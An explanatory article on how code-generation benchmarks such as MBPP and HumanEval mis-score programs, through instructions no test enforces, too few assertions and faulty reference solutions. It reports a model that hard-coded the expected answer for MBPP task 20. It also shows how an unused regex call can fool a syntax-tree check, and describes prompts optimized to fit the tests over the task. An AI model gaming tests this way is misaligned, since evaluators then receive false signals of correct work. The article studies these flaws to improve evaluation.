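# Flaws in code-generation benchmarks: prompt constraints that no test enforces, and weak test suites

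## How a coding benchmark decides that a program is correct

A code-generation benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well a language model writes programs. The model writes code for each task, the benchmark's software runs that code against a set of tests, and the task counts as solved if every test passes. The pass rate is the share of tasks solved. *SWE-IF* (2025) describes this method as dominant across the field, from tasks that ask for one short function to tasks set inside whole software repositories.

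A pass rate measures ability only to the extent that passing the tests means doing what the task asked. Often it doesn't, because some tasks state a requirement that no test checks, and others test the right behaviour but with so few tests that wrong programs pass.

### The parts of a task

The model receives a prompt, which describes the program in ordinary language and usually names the function to write. The tests are mostly assertions, lines of code that call the function on a chosen input and raise an error if the output differs from the expected one. The benchmark author also writes a reference solution, which a model's program need not resemble. Authors run the tests against this solution to confirm that at least one program can pass, and some also use it to produce the expected outputs.

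Two benchmarks from 2021 set the pattern. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, which has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), which has 974 short tasks from crowdworkers with three assertions each. An MBPP prompt normally includes all three assertions, so the model sees every test before it writes its program. Other designs keep some tests hidden. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) gave its system a few public tests to work with, then judged the final program on both the public tests and hidden ones.

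### Why tests replaced text similarity

Before tests became standard, researchers mostly scored generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution. The usual measure was BLEU, borrowed from machine translation, which counts how many short runs of words or symbols in the output also occur in the reference and penalises outputs that are too short. A later variant, CodeBLEU, also compares the programs' syntax and the flow of data through them.

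Text similarity is an unreliable measure of correctness because many differently written programs do the same job. Kulal and colleagues give the example of "if (b)" and "if (b == true)", which are equivalent when b is a true-or-false value. Renaming the variables in a correct program lowers its BLEU score without changing what the program does, while an error that breaks the program may change only one character. Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for the programs their Codex model wrote on HumanEval and plotted correct and incorrect programs separately for four randomly chosen tasks. The scores of the two groups overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. Austin and colleagues also found little correlation between BLEU scores and passing the tests.

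Similarity scores also did poorly when checked against human grades. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) compared six automatic similarity metrics with software developers' grades of generated code. On a set of Python one-liners, no metric could identify the better model with 95% certainty when the scores differed by less than five points out of a hundred, yet researchers had been claiming progress based on smaller differences.

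Text similarity penalizes correct programs that look different from the reference solution. Running tests avoids this problem because the score depends only on what the program does. Chen and colleagues also pointed out that working programmers judge code this way, since a team usually accepts new code only once it passes its tests. But an incorrect program can still get full marks if it behaves correctly on the inputs that the test writers chose.

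### From passes to a score: pass@k

A language model can give a different answer each time it is asked, so researchers sample several programs per task. The standard score, pass@k, is the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. Drawing exactly k programs and checking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n, count the c programs that pass, and compute for each task

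pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

before averaging over all tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is therefore the chance that k programs, picked from the n without replacement, are all failures. If there are fewer than k failures, every pick includes a success and the value is 1.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for a task and three pass. For k = 2, C(7, 2) = 21 of the C(10, 2) = 45 possible pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. If the benchmark has one other task, on which nothing passed, the model's score is the average of 0.53 and 0, about 0.27. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, with n = 10 and c = 3, gives 0.51 for the first task. Chen and colleagues show that this simpler formula is too low on average, and prove that their own formula, used above, is unbiased.

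The score depends heavily on k. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. The count c includes every program that passes the tests, whether or not it is correct. If a model never solves a certain task, but one in fifty of its attempts is a wrong program that passes the tests, its expected score on that task is 2% for pass@1 and 87% for pass@100.

### One prompt, two flaws

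Austin and colleagues print examples from MBPP, including a prompt for a Python function to sort a list "by using merge sort". Merge sort is a specific algorithm that splits a list in half, sorts each half in the same way, then merges the sorted halves. Each of the three assertions supplies a list and checks that the function returns the same numbers in ascending order. The lists are [3, 4, 2, 6, 5, 7, 1, 9], [7, 25, 45, 78, 11, 33, 19] and [3, 1, 4, 9, 8].

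Here is a function that passes all three:

```python
def merge_sort(arr):
    return sorted(arr)
```

A program that just calls the language's built-in sorting function passes the tests without implementing merge sort itself. A lenient grader might still accept it, because the notes in Python's source code describe the built-in sort as "an adaptive, stable, natural mergesort". But a bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are out of order until none remain, is clearly a different algorithm, and it passes too. The model in the paper wrote a real merge sort, but it would have received the same mark for either of the other programs.

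The prompt's instruction about the algorithm is a structural constraint, a requirement on how the code is written. It is also an unenforced constraint, because no test checks it. The requirement that the output be sorted is a behavioural requirement, which a test can check from outputs, and the assertions here address it.

The three assertions form a weak test suite because they check the right behaviour but try too few cases to reject a program that gets it wrong. Suppose a program does use merge sort, but has a bug that keeps only one of two equal numbers when they meet during a merge. Given [2, 1, 2], it returns [1, 2] instead of [1, 2, 2]. It still passes all three assertions, because none of their lists contains a repeated number. Adding an assertion with [2, 1, 2] as its input would catch the bug.

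| Program | MBPP's three assertions | With [2, 1, 2] added | Does what the prompt asks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct merge sort | passes | passes | yes |
| Merge sort that loses repeated numbers | passes | fails | no, wrong output |
| Bubble sort | passes | passes | no, wrong algorithm |

### Why more tests cannot enforce a structural constraint

No choice of test inputs would make a suite that checks only outputs accept a correct merge sort and reject a correct bubble sort. Suppose a test suite is a list of inputs, each with an expected output, and it accepts a program that returns the expected output for every input. Let p be a correct merge sort and q a correct bubble sort, both for lists of whole numbers. Then p(x) = q(x) for every such list x, so any suite accepts both programs or rejects both, however many tests it has.

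Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2026), in *Skeleton Coding*, turn this into a limit on what tests can achieve. Tests based on a correct reference never eliminate a program that behaves identically to it. Among the programs that survive, the share that also meets the structural constraint can therefore be no higher than

P(right behaviour and right structure) / P(right behaviour),

where P is the probability that the model writes such a program in the first place. Say a model writes a correct sorting function 80% of the time, and a correct merge sort 20% of the time. Better tests will weed out the programs that sort wrongly, but at most a quarter of those that pass will ever be merge sorts.

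People who grade student programs faced this difficulty long before anyone benchmarked language models. *Software Verification and Graph Similarity for Automated Evaluation of Students' Assignments* (2012) notes that neither testing nor formal verification can assess whether a student has divided a program sensibly into functions. *Program Equivalence for Assisted Grading of Functional Programs (Extended Version)* (2020) presents a tool that groups submissions by structure, because students who chose different algorithms should get different feedback even when their programs produce the same output.

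The proof covers only tests that check what a program returns, but a benchmark can observe more than that. With a time limit and a very long list, bubble sort would fail where merge sort would finish in time. But heapsort, another fast algorithm, would also finish in time, so a time limit can enforce "be fast" without enforcing "use merge sort". To enforce the choice of algorithm, the benchmark has to inspect the code or record its steps as it runs. The same is true of an instruction in *CIFE* (2025), a benchmark of developer-style requirements: "Implement the solution without using any built-in sorting functions." Searching the code for calls to those functions would catch most violations, while comparing outputs would catch none.

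Some unenforced constraints are easy to test. If a prompt says that an empty list should produce an error message and no test tries an empty list, the missing test is easy to write. Adding tests fixes a weak suite and enforces behavioural requirements that the suite missed, but it does not enforce structural constraints.

### False passes and false fails

A program that violates a stated requirement but passes every test is a false pass. The bubble sort and the merge sort that loses numbers are both false passes on the three original assertions, but for different reasons.

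The opposite error is a false fail, in which a program meets every stated requirement but fails a test. A common cause is an overly strict test, which checks for something the prompt never specified. For example, a fourth assertion might require the sorting function to return an empty list when given Python's None value instead of a list, even though the prompt doesn't mention None. A correct merge sort might reasonably raise an error there, and would be marked wrong. When Austin and colleagues revised part of MBPP by hand, they found tests that compared decimal numbers for exact equality, so that a tiny rounding difference would make a correct answer fail, and tests that required a list to be in a particular order when the order did not matter.

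### Coverage, mutants and the strength of a test suite

The oldest way to detect a weak test suite before a model exploits it is to measure coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Branch coverage is a finer version that checks whether the tests take both paths at each two-way decision in the code. Low coverage is a clear warning, because tests can't catch an error in a line they never run. High coverage is much weaker evidence that a suite is good, because a test can run every line of a sorting function without checking the result.

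Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects faults. A tool makes many copies of a correct program and inserts one small fault into each. The mutation score is the share of these copies, called mutants, that the tests reject.

The merge sort that the model wrote for MBPP shows that a test can run every line of a program and still miss an error. The function begins by returning the list unchanged if its length is less than 2. Changing "less than 2" to "at most 2" produces a mutant that leaves pairs unsorted. The first assertion alone runs every line of the original function, so coverage is 100%. But the mutant still returns the right answer, because the assertion's list splits into the pairs 3 and 4, 2 and 6, 5 and 7, and 1 and 9, which are all already in order. The mutant fails the second assertion, whose list contains the pair 78 and 11.

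A test suite can have high coverage and a low mutation score. In *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had language models write tests for a Java version of HumanEval. For one problem, the tests reached 100% line and branch coverage but a mutation score of only 4%. For a function that checks dates, the model tended to test day 0 and days well inside the month, and often skipped day 1, the only value that exposes a mutant whose lower limit is shifted by one.

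A perfect mutation score is not always possible, because some mutants behave exactly like the original program. In the merge sort, for example, a mutant that changes which of two equal values goes first still produces the same sorted list of whole numbers. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average mutation score of 86.1% for carefully built suites, with about thirty tests per problem and manual repair where scores fell short.

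Researchers have also not settled how well coverage or mutation score predicts whether tests will detect real bugs. Two earlier studies of mostly human-written tests found that much of the apparent relationship vanished after controlling for the number of tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the analysis with about 100,000 tests written by 11 language models. When the code given to the models was free of bugs, both measures helped to show which model wrote the more effective tests. When that code might contain the bug, coverage was no longer a reliable guide, and mutation testing did not apply. Benchmark authors who use these measures therefore depend heavily on the reference solution being correct. By the proof above, even a perfect mutation score would not change the outcome for the bubble sort.

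### An earlier warning from program repair

Researchers in automated program repair, who build tools that fix bugs without human help, had already learned that a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. According to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), early results in the field mostly counted patches that made a program pass its tests, and researchers seldom checked whether the patches were correct. The field now distinguishes passing patches from correct ones. *ComPass* (2026) defines a patch as "plausible" if it passes the tests, and as "correct" only if it also does what the developer's fix was meant to do. A plausible patch that is not correct is "overfitting", the field's term for a false pass.

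*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined GenProg, a well-known patch-generation tool whose developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs, and found that it had correctly fixed 2. For 37 of the 55, no reported patch produced the right outputs even on the existing test inputs. Some of the tests had checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, without checking its output.

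Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting some of the program's functionality. Qi and colleagues built a tool called Kali that could only remove functionality, and it produced correct patches for 3 bugs. They also reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched incorrectly, using tests that exposed the bad patches, and it produced no patches.

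## MBPP: instructions such as "using regex" that no assertion checks

The merge-sort prompt is one of many in MBPP that call for a technique without testing for it. Others call for a regular expression ("regex", a pattern for matching text), a lambda (a small function without a name) or recursion (a function that calls itself), but their tests check only what the function returns. These instructions come from how Google built the dataset, and the people who later repaired it mostly deleted them.

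### Where the instructions came from

Austin and colleagues recruited crowdworkers inside Google who had basic knowledge of Python. Each worker wrote a short problem statement, a function that solves the problem, and three assertions that the function passes. The statement, usually a single sentence, had to be concrete enough that a person could turn it into code without asking for clarification. Workers could look things up on the internet.

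One person therefore wrote the task, the answer and the tests. Someone who has just solved a problem with a regular expression can easily put "using regex" in its description, and may think of it as helpful detail. An assertion only compares the output for a given input with the expected value, so the tests don't check the method. Austin and colleagues ran every reference solution against its own assertions, which finds broken tests but can't reveal a missing one.

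Many of the phrases are probably there because participants copied exercises from teaching sites. Task 4 originally asked for the "largest integers from a given list of numbers using heap queue algorithm", wording that EvalScope, an open-source tool for running benchmarks, still shows to models. (A heap arranges data so that the smallest or largest item is quick to find.) w3resource, a site of programming exercises, has a problem with almost the same sentence, the same list of nine numbers, and the same answer that MBPP's first assertion expects. That exercise belongs to a series on Python's heap module, where naming the method told students what to practise. Task 635, which asks for a function to push all values into a heap and pop off the smallest one at a time, closely follows another w3resource exercise.

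Copying seems to have been common. Dai, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *MHPP*, ran a leak-detection tool over MBPP's test set, and it flagged 65.4% of the tasks as contaminated, meaning that a model may have been trained on them. They suspect this is because the people who wrote the tasks were allowed to use internet references.

### How many prompts name a method

In the Hugging Face copy of MBPP, 12 of the 100 prompts numbered 601 to 700 specify a method with the word "using". No assertion in these 12 tasks checks whether the solution uses that method.

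| Method named in the prompt | Prompts | Task numbers | What would pass without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expression | 5 | 607, 631, 669, 676, 693 | ordinary string operations |
| Lambda (twice together with Python's map function) | 4 | 618, 623, 682, 697 | a plain loop |
| Python's collections module | 2 | 653, 674 | an ordinary dictionary |
| Recursion | 1 | 687 | Python's built-in gcd function |

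Task 635, the heap exercise, is a thirteenth case because its prompt spells out a procedure, though without the word "using". At 12%, the full set of 974 tasks would include about 117 such prompts. This estimate is rough because the sample consists of consecutive tasks from the 374 that Austin and colleagues set aside for fine-tuning, and the test tasks may differ.

Task 631, the oddest of the twelve, asks for a function "to replace whitespaces with an underscore and vice versa" by using regex. The reference solution imports Python's regex module but never uses it. It turns spaces into underscores with an ordinary text replacement, and the line that would turn underscores back into spaces comes after the return statement, so it never runs. All three assertions supply text with spaces and no underscores, so the reference passes even though it does only half the conversion and ignores the regex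 instruction. One more assertion, with an underscore in its input, would expose the missing half of the conversion but would not detect the missing regex.

### The edited subset

Austin and colleagues knew that the raw dataset had faults. Some functions took a list and its length as separate arguments, some prompts were vague ("count the number of squares in a rectangle"), and some tests expected an operation that the prompt never mentioned. They inspected and edited part of the data by hand and kept 426 problems, or 427 in the public file according to the dataset card on Hugging Face. They wanted each problem to have a conventional function signature (the function's name, arguments and return type), a prompt that a human would find unambiguous, and tests that match the prompt.

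The editors' list of faults did not include required methods that no test checks, but they removed some of these requirements anyway. The paper examines 38 problems that the model solved in only one of the two versions. In 15 of them, the editors had changed the prompt but not the tests. Eleven of those edits added detail, while two removed a requirement, such as using a regex.

Deletion looks more thorough in the edited file itself. In the copy on GitVerse, a code-hosting site, none of the first 42 prompts names a method. Task 4 is now to find the n largest integers in descending order, with no mention of a heap. Task 71 is just to write a function to sort a list of elements, although its reference solution is a comb sort, a relative of bubble sort that starts by comparing items far apart. w3resource has an exercise with the same words plus "using Comb sort". The function names still indicate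 the old methods, because the assertions call `heap_queue_largest` and `comb_sort`, and the model normally sees those assertions. It is now unclear whether a function called `comb_sort` has to perform a comb sort.

On 100 problems that appear in both versions, editing raised the share that the largest model solved from 63% to 79%, counting a problem as solved if at least one of the model's 80 samples passed. Two smaller models rose from 48% to 61% and from 35% to 45%. (The tick marks in the paper's table indicate the opposite, but according to its text, scores rose.) The editors had changed the wording of 56 of these problems and the tests of 30, so the gain reflects several kinds of repair. It also includes some random variation, since 12% of the problems that the largest model solved in only one version had not been edited.

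No assertion checks for a regex, so deleting "using regex" from a prompt doesn't change whether a given program passes. It can raise the score only by changing what the model writes. The unenforced instruction can put a model that follows it at a disadvantage, because the model may get the pattern wrong where a simple text replacement would have worked. A model that ignores the instruction avoids that risk and loses no points.

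Some prompts also still don't match their assertions after hand editing. The edited task 16 is to write a function that returns true if a string "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The string "Aaab_abbbc" contains one, starting at its second letter, but the assertion expects False because the reference solution requires the whole string to have that form. A program that follows the prompt literally would be wrongly marked as failing.

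### MBUPP: delete the method, accept more signatures

Uniyal, Singh and colleagues at Microsoft adopted deletion as a policy in *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language* (2024). They list instructions that the assertions don't test, such as "using heap queue", among MBPP's three main problems. The other two are contamination and the need to show the model the assertions so that it can use the right signature.

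Their adapted benchmark, MBUPP, gives the model only a description. They first edited the original descriptions to remove ambiguities and phrases that specified a method. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote three paraphrases of each, using different strategies, and the researchers voted for the best one.

A model that can't see the assertions may reasonably choose a different signature from the one they expect. For example, a function that converts binary numbers to decimal could take the number 100 or the string "100", and could return 4 or "4". MBUPP therefore has several sets of assertions for most tasks. The evaluation software ignores the function's name and accepts a program that passes every assertion in any one set. To build the sets, Uniyal and colleagues had a model attempt each task and reviewed the failures for programs that were correct except for their signature. They added a set of assertions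 for each such mismatch, then looked for other tasks where the same change made sense. Some tasks have 16 additional sets.

They then tested five models, with 25 samples per task, and counted a task as solved if any sample passed. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Original MBPP | New descriptions only | New assertion sets only | MBUPP (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9 | 65.9 | 78.5 | 88.2 |
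| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.2 | 63.5 | 74.5 | 84.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.1 | 66.3 | 75.1 | 83.9 |
| Phi | 54.7 | 61.4 | 69.5 | 81.1 |
| Mistral | 41.4 | 47.0 | 54.9 | 64.0 |

The new assertion sets alone added 12 to 16 points, while the new descriptions alone added 3 to 7. Most of the improvement came from removing false failures, which arose largely because the models could not see the tests. MBPP's usual prompts include the assertions, so a model can copy the function signature from them. The experiment can't isolate the effect of deleting the method phrases, because the new descriptions also changed the rest of the wording.

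Accepting more signatures can let wrong programs pass. One of the transformations swaps a function's arguments, so a subtraction task accepts f(b, a) = a − b as well as f(a, b) = a − b. That is fair if the description leaves the order open, but when the description fixes it, a program that subtracts the wrong way round still passes. MBUPP also remains strict in places. Uniyal and colleagues list it as a knowledge error when a model asked for "camel case" produces "pythonProgram" instead of "PythonProgram", although many programmers use the term for the first form.

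Uniyal and colleagues left the opposite design, a version of MBPP with everything specified, to future work. They sketched it in an earlier draft as MBOPP, for "mostly basic over-specified Python programs". In their example, they add "and return a tuple" to a prompt about finding the elements that two lists share. The model would then have to pass the original assertions, with no alternatives allowed. This would test whether models follow instructions about formats, which assertions can check. The sketch includes no way to check whether a solution uses a regex or a heap.

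### When the method is the request

The case for deletion depends on Uniyal and colleagues' assumption that users "want to obtain any function that does what they describe" and don't care about its syntax. This is reasonable for argument order and data types, since a user who cared about them would probably have mentioned them. It is harder to defend for a method the user specified, because the method is then part of what they described.

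MBPP's history favours deleting instructions that no assertion checks. If a crowdworker copied "using heap queue algorithm" from a lesson, Google had no need for a heap, and removing the phrase takes away nothing that the tests measured. The revised prompt then matches what the assertions check, so a pass more or less shows that the code does what the prompt requires.

But for some tasks, the method is the only reason for the request. Task 687 requests the greatest common divisor of two integers "by using recursion". Python already has a function for that, so someone who only wanted the number would not need a new one. The request makes sense from a student learning recursion or a teacher who wants a worked example. A professional team might also require a heap because the real list will be far longer than nine numbers, or forbid regular expressions because its members find them hard to maintain.

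Deleting the instruction can also change how hard a task is. To answer the original task 71 as written, a model has to know how a comb sort works. After the edit, `return sorted(nums)` is a correct answer. The edited task accurately measures an easier skill, and the benchmark no longer measures whether models follow instructions about method.

The alternative is to keep the instruction and enforce it. On Codewars, a site where programmers set exercises for one another, a commenter told one exercise's creator, "If you want people to use lambda, you have to enforce it." The creator agreed but didn't know how to enforce it.

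### What a syntax-tree check can enforce

For a lambda, the answer takes one line of code. Python's `ast` module can turn a program into a syntax tree, in which every call, loop and definition is a separate node, without running the program. A lambda has its own type of node, so a checker only has to look for one. A regex takes slightly more work. The function below looks for a call to anything in Python's regex module, which is named `re`:

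```python
import ast

def calls_re(code):
    return any(
        isinstance(node, ast.Call)
        and isinstance(node.func, ast.Attribute)
        and isinstance(node.func.value, ast.Name)
        and node.func.value.id == "re"
        for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(code))
    )
```

This check gives the right result for all five reference solutions in the sample that are supposed to use a regex, accepting four and rejecting the one for task 631. A text search for "import re" would have accepted all five, since the solution for task 631 does import the module.

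The check is easy to fool, though, and it also rejects some honest programs. Task 693 asks for a function that removes multiple spaces from a string by using regex. Here are four ways to write it:

| Program | Assertions | Syntax-tree check | Does a regex do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls `re.sub(" +", " ", text)` | passes | accepts | yes |
| Loop that keeps replacing two spaces with one | passes | rejects | no |
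| The same loop, after an unused `re.compile(" +")` | passes | accepts | no |
| Imports `sub` from `re`, then calls `sub(" +", " ", text)` | passes | rejects | yes |

The check gives the wrong result in the last row, and it would make a similar mistake on MBPP's own data. The reference solution to task 4 imports `heapq` as `hq`, so a check for calls on `heapq` would reject it. A better checker would first read the import statements to work out what each name refers to.

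The unused call in the third row is harder to catch, because the checker has to establish that the regex contributes to the answer. One way is to run the program again with the functions in `re` replaced by versions that return nonsense. Programs that rely on the regex would then fail the assertions, while the loop with the unused call would still pass, showing that it doesn't depend on the regex. A program could still evade this check by using a regex to replace each space with a space and doing the actual work in the loop. A model has little reason to write such code when it is answering a prompt. The risk is greater if developers train a model against the check, since any code that passes it is then rewarded.

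A checker can test for recursion by looking for a call from the function to itself. The reference solution to task 687 would pass, but so would a function whose only call to itself is on a line that never runs. The check would also fail a function that leaves the work to a recursive helper, although most programmers would call that function recursive.

Named algorithms are even harder to check, because Python's syntax tree has no node for a merge sort or a comb sort. MBPP's comb sort differs from a bubble sort mainly in the distance between the items it compares, which it divides by 1.3 after each pass. A checker would have to recognize the many ways of writing a comb sort and still reject a bubble sort, although their loops can be nearly identical. Several newer benchmarks score such constraints, partly by having a language model read the code.

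### Three assertions are also too few

Even where MBPP tests the right behaviour, its three assertions per task often let wrong programs pass. Task 11 asks for a function to remove the first and last occurrence of a given character from a string. The assertions use "hello" with "l", "abcda" with "a" and "PHP" with "P", where the character occurs exactly twice. Austin and colleagues noticed that every solution from their best model passed, and that every sampled solution deleted all occurrences. They wrote a harder test, "hellolloll" with "l", for which the right answer is "helollol" but the model's programs would return "heoo".

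To see how common this was, Austin and colleagues wrote adversarial assertions for 50 of the 500 test tasks, with inputs chosen to break a plausible but wrong program. The model had solved 33 of the 50 with the original assertions but solved only 29 with the additional ones, so about 12% of the apparent successes failed. They call this a nontrivial fraction, but also take it as evidence that almost 90% of solutions generalize.

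The sample is small, with four of 33 tasks lost, and a 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 3% to 28%. The loss is also measured in tasks, not individual programs. Each task had 80 samples and still counted as solved if one of them passed the new assertions. The share of individual programs that are false passes, which is what matters for pass@1, could therefore be higher or lower than 12%. EvalPlus later generated extra tests automatically for many more tasks.

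The model's answer to Task 20 was more blatantly wrong. The task is to check whether a number is a Woodall number, a number of the form n × 2ⁿ − 1, such as 1, 7, 23, 63, 159 or 383. The assertions require True for 383 and False for 254 and 200. The model had access to these assertions and wrote a function that returns True only for 383.

Austin and colleagues consider such hard-coding very rare. They have some evidence, since the model solved only three fewer problems when they showed it one assertion instead of three. A model that relied on copying expected answers would have done much worse, because it would have seen only one of the three it needed. But the assertions for task 20 are so weak that a function can pass without hard-coding, by returning True for every odd number.

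Google's edits to the dataset improved neither task. In the edited file on GitVerse, both keep their original three assertions, and the prompt for task 20 asks whether a number is "woodball". In the same file, the reference solution for counting the positive numbers in a list also counts zero, and none of that task's assertions includes a zero.

The unedited tasks contain more errors of this kind, several of them in reference solutions on Hugging Face that pass their own assertions:

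- Task 650 checks whether two arrays are equal. The solution sorts both and forgets to compare the last items, so [1, 2, 3] and [1, 2, 4] count as equal.
- Task 665 moves the first element of a list to the end. If that element occurs more than once, the solution moves every copy.
- Task 669 checks IP addresses by using regex, and its solution does use one. But the pattern contains stray line breaks that Python treats as characters to match, so it rejects valid addresses such as 192.168.0.250.

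The program for task 669 meets the structural constraint but gives wrong answers, the reverse of a program that sorts correctly with the wrong algorithm. Benchmark errors can also make a correct program fail. The prompt for task 670 is to check whether a sequence has a decreasing trend, but its assertions require True for [1, 2, 3] and False for [3, 2, 1]. The reference solution is identical to the one for task 680, which is to check for an increasing trend. A model therefore passes task 670 only if it notices the contradiction and follows the assertions instead of the prompt.

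Dai and colleagues estimated how often flaws in the dataset cause a strong model such as GPT-4 to fail. They traced 18.82% of the errors to the tasks, with 10.59% due to unclear descriptions and 8.23% due to missing constraints or incorrect tests. Since they studied only failures, their figures don't include false passes such as the solutions to task 11.

### How researchers score MBPP in 2025 and 2026

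MBPP remains in regular use, and a solution still counts as correct if it passes the assertions. The *MBPP* implementation in Inspect Evals, a collection maintained by the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses the test portion of the edited subset. This avoids many of the instructions to use a method that no assertion checks, but keeps the weak tests. The implementation puts the assertions in the prompt, takes five samples per task by default and reports pass@1, pass@2 and pass@5. EvalScope includes the original task 4, with its instruction to use a heap, among the worked examples it shows the model before each problem. Two scores labelled "MBPP" may therefore come from prompts that differ in whether they include such unchecked instructions.

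Researchers also use MBPP to compare training methods on small models. *LightMTP* (2026) trains on tasks 601 to 974 and evaluates on tasks 511 to 600, running each program against the task's three assertions with a five-second limit. It compares six methods, taking ten samples from each for each of the 90 problems. The best method had 6.4% of its samples pass and the worst 4.0%, a difference of about 21 programs in 900. With so few passes, a couple of tasks whose assertions accept wrong programs could change the ranking.

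Other studies build on MBPP's tests. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) makes the task descriptions ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, then grades the resulting code with the original test cases. If "using regex" were removed from a description, those tests could not show whether the model had noticed the omission. *CHORD* (2026), which studies the detection of false or unfounded model output, includes the assertions in the task specification. When the code can't be run, an evaluator judges it against the reference solution and the tests, so a faulty reference like the one for task 650 could mislead the evaluator.

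Adding tests exposes some of the weak programs. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) uses MBPP+, EvalPlus's extended version of MBPP, which has 378 tasks in EvalScope's copy. One task concerns Armstrong numbers, such as 153, which equals the sum of the cubes of its three digits. Simple programs often pass on small integers and fail on 20-digit numbers.

*SePO* (2026) describes a system that automatically rewrites the general instructions a model receives before each task. When the system optimized for MBPP's pass rate, its best instructions told the model to work through every supplied test by hand before writing any code, and to try different interpretations of unclear arguments until one fit the expected outputs. They also told it to leave out checks on an input's range "unless the test cases explicitly demand it". This is good advice for passing MBPP, but on task 670 it would lead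 a model to return True for an increasing sequence when the prompt asked for a decreasing one.

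## HumanEval: what eighty times more tests revealed

HumanEval was designed more carefully than MBPP to avoid familiar exercises, but it also has too few tests. Chen and colleagues wrote all 164 problems by hand because their model had trained on a large share of GitHub, where answers to existing exercises are easy to find. They noted more than ten public repositories with solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. Each prompt contains a function signature and a docstring, a description at the top of the function that usually includes a few worked examples. The model writes the rest of the function without seeing the tests.

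Chen and colleagues report an average of 7.7 tests per problem, while Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, counted 9.6. The higher figure includes four problems, such as adding two numbers, whose test code generates random inputs and compares the results with a reference. Each of these has over 100 tests by that count. Without them, the average is 7.3 and the maximum is 26. The remaining difference from 7.7 probably comes from different ways of counting.

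### Problem 58: a sorted list that loses its order

Problem 58 asks for the sorted, unique elements that two lists have in common. ChatGPT's answer amounted to this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    common_elements = list(set(l1).intersection(l2))
    common_elements.sort()
    return list(set(common_elements))
```

The third line sorts the list correctly, but the last line converts it to a set and back. A Python set holds each value once and doesn't guarantee any order. The original tests check for sorted order by comparing the output with a sorted list, yet this program passes them.

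It passes because of how Python stores small sets. The standard interpreter starts a set with eight slots, numbered 0 to 7. It puts a small positive whole number in the slot that matches the number's remainder after division by 8, if that slot is free. Converting the set to a list reads the slots in order.

| Input lists | Common elements | Slots | Program returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | [2, 3], correct |
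| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4] | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | [2, 3, 4], correct |
| [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] | 1, 6, 8 | 1, 6, 0 | [8, 1, 6], wrong |

The first two rows are original tests, and Liu and colleagues added the third. The number 8 has remainder 0 when divided by 8, so it comes out first. Numbers from 0 to 7 always come out in ascending order, so adding more tests whose common elements all lay in that range would not have caught the bug.

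### How EvalPlus generates tests

Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a system that adds tests to an existing benchmark. They applied it to HumanEval and called the result HumanEval+. It works as follows:

1. EvalPlus shows ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing test inputs, and asks for new inputs that would exercise difficult cases. Three versions of this request yield about 30 "seed" inputs per problem.
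2. A conventional program picks an input from the pool and makes a small change suited to its data type. It raises or lowers a whole number by one, for example, or removes, repeats or replaces an item in a list. Valid results join the pool and can change again. An hour of this per problem produces about 1,000 further inputs. Liu and colleagues call the technique type-aware mutation. It alters inputs, whereas the mutation testing described earlier puts faults into programs.
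3. A contract filters out invalid inputs. This is a set of assertions about what the function may receive, such as `assert n > 0`. Liu and colleagues wrote contracts by hand for 83 of the 164 problems.
4. EvalPlus runs the model's program and the reference solution on every remaining input and compares their outputs, a method called differential testing. The outputs must match exactly, except that decimal numbers may differ slightly.
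5. An optional last step selects a much smaller set of tests that catches nearly as many wrong programs.

HumanEval+ has an average of 764.1 tests per problem, about 80 times the original number.

ChatGPT supplies only the test inputs, and the expected outputs come from running the reference solution. Asking a model for both would have been riskier. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, had a language model write complete tests from short task descriptions, and those tests rejected 33% of the correct programs. When the model also received a detailed list of rules for each task, its tests rejected none.

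### Faulty reference solutions

Differential testing needs correct reference solutions, but some of HumanEval's were defective. Liu and colleagues wrote new solutions for all the problems, ran them against the originals, and found defects in 18 of the originals (11%). Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow on inputs of reasonable size.

Problem 124, which asks for a function to check whether a date is valid, is among the ten. Its reference solution contains this condition, meant to reject impossible days in the months that have 30:

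```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the condition is true whenever the day is above 30, whatever the month. The function therefore rejects 12-31-1999 and every other valid date that falls on the 31st. Brackets around `day < 1 or day > 30` would fix the bug.

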